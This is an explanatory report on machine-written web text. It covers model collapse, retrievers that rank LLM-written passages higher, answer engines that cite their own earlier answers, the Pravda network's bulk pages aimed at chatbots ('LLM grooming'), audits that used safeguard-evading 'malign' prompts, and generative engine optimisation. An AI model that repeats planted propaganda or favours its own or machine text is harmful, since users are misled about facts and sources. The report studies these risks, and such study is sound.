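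For the same reason, the verifier limits how good the model can get. Yi and colleagues proved that the linear model eventually settles on the verifier's estimate of the rule. Suppose the true value is 10 and the verifier's estimate is 11. A model that starts at 13 improves as it moves towards 11, but one that starts at 10.5 gets worse. In the linear model, a stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where it ends. Yi and colleagues report that their experiments with a 135-million-parameter language model trained to summarise news articles also fit the theory, which predicts that early gains level off and may reverse unless the verifier is perfectly reliable.

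The source of the verifier's knowledge therefore matters. When a developer runs a computer program or checks the answer to a sum, the result doesn't depend on what any model wrote earlier. But a language model judging an essay may have learned from the same web pages as the model that wrote it, and will then tend to accept the errors they share. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) makes a similar point about networks of models that learn from one another. In its mathematical setting, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the data come from a stable source. Collapse depends on whether an unstable source feeds into the model, directly or through other models.

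A filter can also improve quality while reducing variety. Yi and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Ferbach and colleagues in which people pick the outputs they prefer and the next model trains on those. The model converges on the highest-rated kind of output and loses the rest. People do something similar when they ask a chatbot for several drafts and post the one they like best.

### Ability and variety in deployed models

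Schaeffer and colleagues observed in 2025 that models were still improving while machine text spread across the web. Developers were also using far more data during those years. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The improvement is evidence against the prediction that a polluted web would soon make new models useless, and the research in this section does not imply that the models people use today must be getting worse.

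Improvements in newer models don't show that machine text is harmless, because computing power, datasets and filtering all increased at the same time. A model can improve overall and still be worse than it would have been with cleaner data. To measure that difference, a developer would have to train two models with the same computing budget and amount of text, one with recent machine-written pages and one with human pages in their place. Dolezal and colleagues write that the 35% share turns model collapse from a theoretical risk into "an empirical concern", but they measured web pages and did not test any models. They expect the effect mainly in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from bulk text. Later stages, which tune a model's behaviour, mostly use newly made data or feedback from test environments.

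Average scores are also a poor way to detect the loss that Schaeffer and colleagues consider most likely. If 1% of the questions in a test concern rare subjects and a model loses all its knowledge of them, its score drops by at most one percentage point. A modest gain on common subjects would hide that drop. Yet the model would no longer work for someone who speaks the minor dialect or has a disease that few web pages describe. Shumailov and colleagues add that low-probability events often matter most to marginalised groups.

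Conversely, a model may make more mistakes on average and still produce a wide range of text, as happens in the bell-curve example when the centre drifts before the spread has shrunk much. To distinguish loss of ability from loss of variety, developers need tests of rare subjects and measures of how much a model's answers differ from each other, as well as an overall score.

Developers already have part of the remedy. Shumailov and colleagues foresaw a "first mover advantage" for companies that collected web text before LLMs were in wide use, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading laboratories already have such collections. These collections preserve rare older material, but they contain nothing about events since 2022. To cover those events, developers depend on new pages, many of which are machine-written. Answer engines draw on the same pages without any retraining.

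## Answer engines that read machine-written pages

An answer engine can use a new page as soon as the page is in its search index. For example, a user might ask, "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" (Twitch is a live-streaming site used mostly for video games.) The engine typically splits the question into several search queries. A program called a retriever finds pages that are likely to be relevant, and a ranker puts them in order. An LLM reads the top few and writes one answer with links to some of them. The owner of a gaming site might then have an LLM turn that answer into an article and publish it. When another user asks about streamers, the engine may retrieve the article and base its new answer partly on its old one.

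People write some of the pages, ask the questions and usually decide what to publish, but the loop continues even if none of them checks an answer.

### Few sources per answer, from a wide range of sites

Answer engines show users fewer sources than a page of search results does. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six answer engines, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Answers cited 4.3 pages on average, while the first page of traditional results listed 10.3. Grok cited no sources in 82% of its responses, and Gemini cited none in 38%.

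Across all the queries, though, the answer engines spread their citations over websites slightly more evenly than Google and Bing did. Of the domains in the study, 37% appeared only in the answer engines' citations, 38% appeared in both kinds of engine, and the remaining quarter appeared only in Google or Bing. The 37% exaggerates the difference, because six answer engines will turn up more unusual sites than two search engines even if they all choose in the same way. But the average overlap between single engines was also less than 40%.

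Compared with traditional search results, the answer engines tended to cite less popular sites, with easier text and more neatly structured pages. The cited sources were no more credible. An LLM can easily produce readable, well-structured pages, but it can't make a site popular without other people's cooperation.

### Source bias

In 2024 Dai and colleagues used an LLM to rewrite passages without changing their meaning, and mixed the rewrites with the originals. Retrievers based on neural networks tended to rank the machine version higher, an effect they named source bias. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the effect with four retrievers. On 300 test queries about scientific claims, one of the four, ANCE, ranked a relevant human passage first 15.3% of the time and a machine rewrite of a relevant passage first 24.7%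 of the time.

All four retrievers also shared a training set, MS MARCO, which is a large collection of search queries with passages marked as relevant. To test whether this training caused the bias, Xion and Nejdl compared a retriever called Contriever before and after different kinds of further training. Contriever is also available in a version trained without relevance labels. The table gives results for 7,830 test questions from the Natural Questions collection.

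| Contriever's further training | Relevant human passage ranked first | Relevant machine rewrite ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human passages from Natural Questions | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Machine rewrites of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

The same retriever can favour human-written or machine-written text, depending on its training. The last row also suggests a slower loop. If developers train retrievers on web text that is increasingly machine-written, the retrievers may rank machine text higher and make it more visible.

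Xion and Nejdl write that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings toward machine text, but their tables include two retrievers that had strongly favoured machine text on Natural Questions and were nearly neutral after that training. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer support, from a larger comparison of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels leaned toward machine text in all 70 of their tests, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance. The other eight gave mixed results. The researchers then trained three of those eight on MS MARCO. These three had leaned toward machine text in 16 of their 42 tests before the training, and did so in 38 afterward.

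Huang and colleagues trace this bias to the relevance labels used in training. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant are on average more fluent than the rest and use slightly more specific words. LLM text differs from human text in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to use these traits as a shortcut for relevance will score machine text higher. The labels are an outside signal, but they can still teach a retriever to favour machine-like prose, which the labellers were never asked to judge. The researchers reduced the bias by choosing irrelevant training examples that matched the relevant ones in these traits and, in finished retrievers, by removing the part of each passage's numerical representation that tracks them.

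An earlier explanation relied on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. A group that included Dai argued in *Perplexity Trap* (2025) that retrievers overrate predictable documents, and LLM text is usually more predictable. Xion and Nejdl tested this on pairs of human and machine passages, measuring perplexity with the retriever's own network. The more predictable passage got the higher relevance score only about half the time or less. Huang and colleagues did find a link between predictability and score, but the correlations were at most 0.033 in size, which would explain about a thousandth of the variation in scores. Predictability may be one trait that retrievers learn to reward, but it is a weak explanation on its own.

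Keyword rankers, which score a page by how well its words match the words of the query, have no built-in preference for either kind of text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, showed that such rankers on average favour documents that use words in the same proportions as the queries do. For one common type, the average score of a set of documents is approximately

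Σ *P*<sub>Q</sub>(*w*) × ln *P*<sub>D</sub>(*w*),

where the sum runs over all words *w*, and *P*<sub>Q</sub> and *P*<sub>D</sub> are the word's shares in the queries and the documents. Suppose that people use "cheap" 80% of the time and "affordable" 20%, while an LLM uses each half the time. When a person writes the query, human pages score 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50, and machine pages score −0.69, so human pages rank higher. When an LLM rewrites the query, human pages drop to −0.92 and machine pages stay at −0.69.

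The team's tests supported this. BM25, a widely used keyword ranker, favoured human-written pages in all eight collections when people wrote the queries. When GPT-4 rewrote the queries, that preference shrank in every collection and very slightly reversed in three. Answer engines often write their own search queries, so human-written pages lose much of this advantage.

### LLMs that choose between descriptions

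Retrieval decides which pages the LLM sees. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) studied a simplified version of the next step, in which an LLM chooses between texts. They gave LLMs two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by an LLM, and asked which product to recommend to a client. The final version, published in *PNAS* in 2025, also covers scientific papers and films, and uses five models both to write the texts and to choose between them.

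*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the final data. The five models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. The human comparison matters because an LLM's description might simply be better. In the 2024 preprint, which relied on a small number of research assistants, people also preferred GPT-4's scientific abstracts, 60% of the time, so quality may partly explain the models' preference for those. It is harder to explain the product result by quality.

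The order of the two texts also had a large effect. Some models usually picked whichever came first, which can hide a preference for the LLM's text. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first text in 80% of cases and chooses the LLM's text in 90% of the rest. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so the first-text choices would split evenly, and the measured preference would be only 58% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%).

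A model might also favour its own text over text from other LLMs, which researchers call self-preference. Żatuchin found little sign of it here. After adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how often each chooser picked machine text in general, models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study would very probably have detected a preference of five points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI engines describe brands, which gives him a stake in the question, though the data are public. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Results elsewhere are mixed. In another test, which he cites, eight of 20 LLM judges favoured their own output over equally good alternatives and nine marked it down.

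### Twenty synthetic pages for every ten originals

Source bias experiments compare pairs of texts, whereas Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), of the search company NAVER, tested what happens when synthetic pages are gradually added to a whole pool of search results. For *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, they took 1,000 queries with known answers from MS MARCO and collected ten Google results for each. They then had GPT-5-nano, a cheap model of the kind a content farm might use, write 20 articles per query, each combining a random selection of the original pages and including distinctive keywords from them. They added the articles one at a time, ranked the pool with BM25 or an LLM, and had an LLM answer from the ten highest-ranked pages. A stronger model judged the answers.

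| Synthetic share of pool | In top ten, keyword ranker | Correct answers, keyword ranker | In top ten, LLM ranker | Correct answers, LLM ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 80.0% | 70.2% |

At the halfway point, the pool for each query holds ten original pages and ten synthetic ones, so ranking that favored neither kind would put five of each in the top ten. The keyword ranker's top ten contained 6.8 synthetic pages and 3.2 originals, and the LLM ranker's contained 7.6 and 2.4. A synthetic page was therefore about twice as likely as an original to reach the top ten under the keyword ranker, and about three times as likely under the LLM ranker. Synthetic pages made up more than three-quarters of the pages cited in the answers.

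Accuracy barely changed, even though the judge rated 66.8% of the synthetic pages correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals. The synthetic pages probably did better because an article compiled from several pages is more likely to include the answer than any one of those pages.

Yu and colleagues call this the first stage of "retrieval collapse", in which synthetic pages dominate the results while answers still look accurate. It shows that answer accuracy is a poor warning signal. But the synthetic pages reached the top ten partly because the researchers had them written to contain the right keywords. The ranker matched keywords and had no built-in preference for machine text. Errors also had no chance to build up over successive rounds, because every synthetic article drew directly on original pages rather than on earlier synthetic ones.

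In the second stage that Yu and colleagues describe, low-quality or malicious pages get in. To test this, they had an LLM write attention-grabbing articles without seeing the originals, then replace facts with plausible false ones. Only 38.4% of these pages were correct. They made up 24% of the keyword ranker's top ten at the halfway point and 19% at the end, but the LLM that wrote the answers gave them at most 0.5% of its citations. The LLM ranker kept nearly all of them out of its top ten. The LLMs worked well as defenders here, though pages written without the originals may have been easy to reject as off-topic.

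With keyword ranking, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% as false pages accumulated. Yu and colleagues treat this drop as evidence of harm, but it could be noise, because accuracy also varied between 66.6% and 69.0% with the LLM ranker, which let almost no false pages through. They also added the false pages to a pool of original pages, not to one that synthetic pages already dominated, so the experiment can't show that the first stage leads to the second.

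### Engines that retrieve their own answers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) study a repeated loop. Both work for Graphite, the search-marketing agency behind the estimate that half of new articles are machine-written, and some of their questions came from the firm's prompt-tracking tool. A marketing firm can profit when clients believe that a single article can sway an answer engine. The same possibility attracts people who plant pages.

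Druck and Smith started with 1,019 questions, mostly comparisons, such as which Twitch streamers are best, and the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in response. In each round, a model answered the same question ten times from its set of reference pages. It then expanded one or more of those answers into "self-authored" articles, which could serve as references in the next round. For comparison questions, they counted the answers as collapsed if all ten named exactly the same items. For more general questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, they had GPT-5.2 compare ten pairs of answers and counted the answers as collapsed if it judged every pair to be paraphrases.

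Of 1,528 simulations with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, 79.6% ended in collapse. The following totals group the twelve experiments by design.

| Design | How self-authored articles enter | Simulations | Collapsed at the start | Collapsed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | They replace every reference in each round | 158 | 13% | 89% |
| Replace One | One of them replaces an original in each round | 368 | 7% | 87% |
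| Search | They join a pool and compete to be retrieved | 1,002 | 8% | 75% |

As a control, Druck and Smith ran the process without adding any of the model's own articles, and the answers kept their normal variety. Repeating a question is therefore not enough to make the answers converge. But they did not test adding another model's articles, or a person's, round after round, so it is hard to say how much of the collapse depends on the model reading its own work and how much would follow from adding any series of similar pages.

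In Druck and Smith's Replace One design, including one self-authored article among five to ten references raised the share of collapsed comparison questions from 3% to 22.8%. Replacing every reference raised it only to 28.7%. Self-authored articles were also cited 38.9% of the time, against 9.4% for the machine-written originals and 7.4% for the human-written ones. Some of that gap reflects quality, since GPT-5.2 rated the self-authored articles higher on most measures, especially for answering the question directly. After adjustment for eight quality ratings, self-authorship still added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being machine-written added nothing.

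They interpret this as self-preference, but can't tell whether the model responds to its own style or to its own conclusions. Żatuchin's results make style the less likely explanation, since models showed no clear preference for their own prose when every description covered the same facts. He also cites a 2024 experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models did favour passages they had generated, but those passages restated claims the models already tended to make. The result could also arise without self-preference, because a self-authored article summarises all the original references and can therefore support more of the next answer than any one of them.

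#### How realistic are the simulations?

The Replace All and Replace One designs guarantee that the engine retrieves the self-authored articles, which would have to compete with other pages on the real web. The Search design removes that guarantee, but its pool contains only the original references and the model's own articles. It also picks text by similarity of meaning, without the links or reputation that a web search engine can use.

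None of the designs adds new human-written pages. With ten original pages and 30 self-authored articles, the articles make up 75% of the pool. If one new human page arrived with each article, they would make up 43%. The articles might still dominate the results, as synthetic pages did in Yu and colleagues' halfway pool, but human pages would not be steadily disappearing. Druck and Smith left new pages out because they would have had to guess the rates, and they expect cheap machine text to keep gaining share anyway. That seems plausible for popular product comparisons, where many sites compete for the same searches, but it is less clear for subjects that attract few content farms.

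They also measured how much machine-written text ChatGPT cited. The detector GPTZero classed 38.9% of the references for their questions as wholly or partly machine-written in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. Both figures are well above the 18% that Graphite found among citations in 2025, but Graphite used a different detector and different search terms. In June the share was 45.8% for comparison questions and 27.5% for the more general ones. People who ask which product to buy are therefore probably more exposed to machine-written sources than the overall average suggests, and people who ask about other things are probably less exposed.

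These figures show that answer engines read a lot of machine-written text. In the simulations, only pages that began as the same engine's answers triggered collapse, and nobody outside the companies can easily tell how many of the pages are of that kind. Machine-written pages were already among the originals at the start of the Replace One test, when 97% of comparison questions still got varied answers. Druck and Smith therefore present collapse as a risk and do not claim that it is already happening.

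### One right answer, or several reasonable ones

Users should want identical answers to a question with one right answer, so Druck and Smith left such questions out. For these questions, the concern is whether the loop settles on a true answer.

Yu and colleagues' figures suggest that a loop could improve the average page while making some errors harder to correct. Their engine answered 68% of questions correctly, while 52% of the original pages were correct. An article that repeats the engine's answer is therefore more likely to be right than the average original page. But when the engine is wrong, every new article repeats the mistake.

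Suppose three of the ten pages on a question are right, the engine gives the majority's answer, and ten new articles repeat that wrong answer. If the LLM ranker ranks these pages as it did in Yu and colleagues' halfway pool, each original has a 24% chance of reaching the top ten, so the top ten will contain 0.7 correct pages on average instead of three. If seven of the original pages were right, the new articles would be right too, and the number of correct pages in the top ten would rise from seven to about nine. Overall accuracy might not change, but the wrong answers would be much harder to correct. Neither experiment tested this, because Yu and colleagues ran only one generation of articles.

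Facts that change pose a similar problem. After a company appoints a new chief executive, the first page to give the new name has to compete with all the older articles, which were correct when they were published. Ranking by date would help if sites did not keep publishing new articles based on old answers.

Questions of judgement have no ground truth, so a loop can lose good answers without producing a false one. Which answers survive depends partly on chance. Druck and Smith ran the Twitch question nine times and got a different final set of streamers each time. When they asked for the best video games of all time, all ten first-round answers included *Half-Life*, but none did by the tenth round. Items that appeared in every first-round answer still dropped out 7% to 10% of the time, and less common ones dropped out far more often.

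A user who asks once would not notice any of this, because one list of ten good games looks much like another and either will do for someone who just wants something to play. It hurts the people whose work has dropped off the list and users with less common tastes. New opinions from people who had played the missing games could restore them to the list, but fact-checking would not. Druck and Smith point out that detecting machine-written text would only partly help. If a critic gets a list of films from ChatGPT and writes the article by hand, the article will pass any AI-text detector but add no new opinion about which films are best.

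## Propaganda and marketing written for machines to read

Some publishers put pages on the web mainly so that answer engines will pick them up. The most closely studied case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites copy all their content from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

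The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted about 20,000 articles every 48 hours and estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million a year. Hardly anyone reads them. One of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT, and the network's accounts on X averaged 23 followers. The network's output may have slowed. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites figures from the German broadcaster NDR that put the German edition's output at over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but at only 100 a day this June.

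The American Sunlight Project concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably meant for machines. It coined the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that language models will absorb and repeat it. Its researchers claimed only a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, said it had confirmed the strategy. Its most direct evidence is a talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist, who said that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". But NewsGuard does not name Dougan as one of the network's operators. Money could also explain the network. Copying and machine translation cost very little, and Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence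 to justify their budgets, as Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. A contractor paid for volume would have reason to run sites that nobody reads.

Planted pages can affect a chatbot's answer through the model's training data or through the search it runs to answer a question. NewsGuard's clearest examples involve search. When its staff asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its findings. The chatbot probably found the article through search, since a model is unlikely to have learned from it in training so soon. Influence through training is harder for outsiders to see, but developers can guard against it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network's domains from the data before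 training the model.

### A third of answers or a twentieth

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. For each claim it wrote an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt designed to produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 34% repeated the claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. NewsGuard counted an answer as repeating the claim even if it added a caution. Only 56 answers linked to a false Pravda story.

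NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each type of prompt, so the headline figure doesn't show how often chatbots get ordinary questions wrong. If they had complied with every malign prompt and handled all the others correctly, the total would have been 33%, almost exactly the headline figure. They did fail on some ordinary questions, since four of the ten presented the effigy story as true.

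Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit on 22 April 2025. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 prompts, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Two-thirds of the answers supporting false claims came from Gemini. Nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot, so it must have cited the network in roughly 30% of its answers.

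Pravda citations were most common on obscure subjects. For five prompts that closely matched detailed stories on Pravda sites, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia, 12.5% of answers cited the network. The figure was 9% for five prompts adapted from NewsGuard's audit and zero for three claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When the engine searches for one of these subjects, it finds only the propaganda and uses it in its answer.

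The wording of a question also affects the answer. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", referring to Trump's social network, six of the ten chatbots explained a ban that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, lists no Pravda citations for that question. Wording may not fully explain the difference, because NewsGuard had published its widely cited report in the meantime, which gave the chatbots a good source. When a writer for UTS (2025), an Australian university, tried two of NewsGuard's prompts that November, ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Publicising chatbots' errors in this way partly corrects them, so later tests of the same claims will tend to show better results.

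The academic audit's 416 answers also provide less evidence than 416 independent answers would, because they came from 13 questions asked 32 times each, and three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked again. One additional question that fooled every chatbot would have raised the rate from 5% to 12%.

### The audits since

Later audits used different questions and counted different things. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested four chatbots on five broad subjects connected with the war. *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine), a report for the think tank Demos, used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian operation that poses as a human rights group. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 15 recent false claims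 spread by Russia, China and Iran. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered only subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims, a third of prompts malign | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 claims, from famous to obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
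| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five broad subjects | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| Miller and colleagues, 2026 | 50 claims from one operation | Serving the operation's aim | 17% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 recent claims, neutral and leading | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Only subjects without mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 70–71% |

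GDI's figure is lower if only answers that presented a claim as true are counted. Claude Sonnet 5 did this in 28% of the answers that repeated a claim and Mistral Large in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on contested or false claims. Those shares are still several times Alyukov and colleagues' 5%, which is expected because GDI picked questions for which good sources were missing. At the other extreme, a Ukrainian analyst asked six models about seven of the best-known Russian narratives, and the Western models were mostly accurate, as 24 Канал's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports. A government with influence over a chatbot's developer has less need to plant pages, and the Russian company Yandex's chatbot endorsed the Kremlin's version in six of its seven Russian-language answers (86%).

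Maristany de las Casas measured the effect of wording within a single audit. Russian state-attributed sources came up 11% of the time for neutral questions, 18% for leading questions, and 24% for demands for evidence to back a fixed opinion. Only two links in the investigation led to the Pravda network.

These rates don't show how often users encounter propaganda, because nobody outside the companies knows how often people ask such questions. Google objected that the queries in NPR's test were "rare". In that test, the chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above search results did worse than the links.

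### Flooding and missing sources

Alyukov and colleagues treat the lack of other sources as a rival explanation to grooming. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, rather than mainly those on obscure subjects. But mass publication should have its first effects where it has the least competition, so both explanations predict this clustering. The clustering does show that the network's millions of articles did not displace good coverage where it existed.

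The argument about intent is stronger. A network built to exploit gaps would concentrate on obscure stories, but Pravda copies everything, including stories that Western media cover heavily. However, an attacker can create a gap by inventing an event. GDI asked about Russia's capture of Volnoye, a place in Ukraine. According to GDI, the capture never happened, so mainstream outlets had not covered it.

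### Selling a place in the answer

Companies pay for a legal version of this, called generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to make answer engines more likely to retrieve, cite or summarise a client's pages. A client may want a place on a list of recommended products, a favourable description or a link. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) counts more than 50 GEO firms and puts the industry's size at about $1 billion in 2025. A place in the answer is valuable because answers cite few pages, and a company left out is much less visible than one halfway down a page of search results.

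Zhang and colleagues found that the sites answer engines favour have simpler text and neater structure, and link more often to reputable sources. This is only a correlation. Careful publishers tend to do all of these things, so a site that copies them may not be cited more. Experiments give better evidence of how a text affects a model that reads it. In Laurito and colleagues' test, LLMs mostly chose products with machine-written descriptions, and in Druck and Smith's simulations a single new article could sway the answer. Both tests guaranteed that the model would read the text. On the real web, a page first has to be retrieved ahead of its competitors, and neither test measured whether an agency can achieve that.

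Miller and his co-authors argue that propagandists now use the same techniques. They found 437 different links to the Foundation's material across a cluster of sites that made one source look like many. Of the pages they audited, 98% gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* objects that the questions were leading and that the report never shows that anyone rigged the sites for AI. This permission is weak evidence of intent, because ordinary publishers give it too. For example, Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) carries a tag that lets search engines show excerpts of any length.

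Much generative engine optimization (GEO) is harmless. Clear headings, for example, also help human readers. GEO becomes deceptive when a firm invents sources or passes off its own sites as independent. Such deception may be harder to correct than propaganda. Fact-checkers can establish whether Zelensky banned an app, but there is no correct answer to which running shoe is best, and sellers write most of the available material about many products.

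The operators give little detail in their public statements. OpenAI said that ChatGPT draws on a wide range of sources, filters harmful content and works to detect covert influence campaigns, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Microsoft told NPR that its answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed queries that NPR reported to Microsoft no longer produce an AI summary, which fixes those queries but not similar ones. In these replies, which concern propaganda, the companies don't explain how their engines treat commercial pages written to win citations.

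### Counting reports and counting sources

An engine that treats repetition as agreement is easy to mislead. Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at 1 to 1, and a competent reporter is three times as likely to publish the claim if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 3 to 1. Ten independent reports raise them to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1, but ten copies of one report leave them at 3 to 1. Sites that would publish the claim whether or not it was true add nothing, even if there are 150 of them.

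So the engine has to find out where each report came from and how reliable the source is. Claude did this in GDI's test, saying that every report it had found of Volnoye's capture came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral Large, asked the same question eight times, sometimes said Russia had taken the village and sometimes said there was no evidence of it.

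The origin of propaganda is harder to trace when other sites repost it. When answering prompts in Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. False personas on social platforms can make a claim appear to have more witnesses. Propaganda can also gain credibility when reputable sites link to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia articles.

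Blocking known sites keeps most of them out of search results but may not change a chatbot's answers much. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number that agreed with the claim barely changed (10 and 13 of 34), though the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. NewsGuard had warned that blocking Pravda would leave the original sources of its stories in place. Trusting only famous outlets can exclude useful sources. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish, and a chatbot found the debunking for him.

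When no reliable source exists, an engine can report that or decline to answer. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most chatbots declined to answer questions about news and politics in 2024. A year later they answered more of these questions, and the share of false answers in NewsGuard's general news audit had risen from 18% to 35%.

The more lasting remedy is to publish the accurate information that is missing. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months of testing. Some chatbots began giving correct answers within days, often citing Full Fact's new articles, while others kept giving the wrong answer. But the fact-checkers had to research each claim before publishing a correction, while the Pravda network was copying about 10,000 articles a day, by the American Sunlight Project's count.

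## Community Notes: AI writes the correction, people decide whether it appears

Volunteers do much of the fact-checking on X, formerly Twitter. Contributors to its Community Notes programme can propose a short correction, usually with sources, to go under a misleading post. Other contributors rate the note, and the public sees it only if it passes. The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta, YouTube and TikTok have since built similar systems. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, from X's team (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), cites a study that found a 46% drop in reposts once a post carried a note.

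The programme's founding principle is that users, not the company or an AI, decide which notes appear. X has let AI systems write notes since September 2025, and by June 2026 a single AI writer wrote more than half of the notes the public saw.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide. X's algorithm looks instead for notes that people on both sides find helpful. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models each rating as

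predicted rating = *μ* + *i*<sub>u</sub> + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>u</sub> × *f*<sub>n</sub>.

Here *μ* is the overall mean, and the rater intercept, *i*<sub>u</sub>, measures how generous this rater usually is. The rater factor, *f*<sub>u</sub>, places the rater on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor, *f*<sub>n</sub>, measures how far the note appeals to one end of that scale. The note intercept, *i*<sub>n</sub>, measures the approval that the other terms don't explain. The algorithm infers the factors from past ratings, without being given data on how the raters vote. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that negative rater factors largely match left-leaning raters and positive ones right-leaning raters.

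A note appears if its intercept is high enough. The basic threshold in X's published rules is 0.40, and some notes must also pass other tests. Suppose that *μ* is 0.5, every rater is equally generous (*i*<sub>u</sub> = 0), and the factor is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right.

| Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Note factor | Note intercept | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
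| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For the first note, the left's ratings require 0.5 + *i*<sub>n</sub> − *f*<sub>n</sub> = 1 and the right's require 0.5 + *i*<sub>n</sub> + *f*<sub>n</sub> = 0. The only solution is a factor of −0.5 and an intercept of zero, so the factor term accounts for all the praise. The solution would be the same if raters on the left outnumbered those on the right nine to one, making 90% of the ratings favourable.

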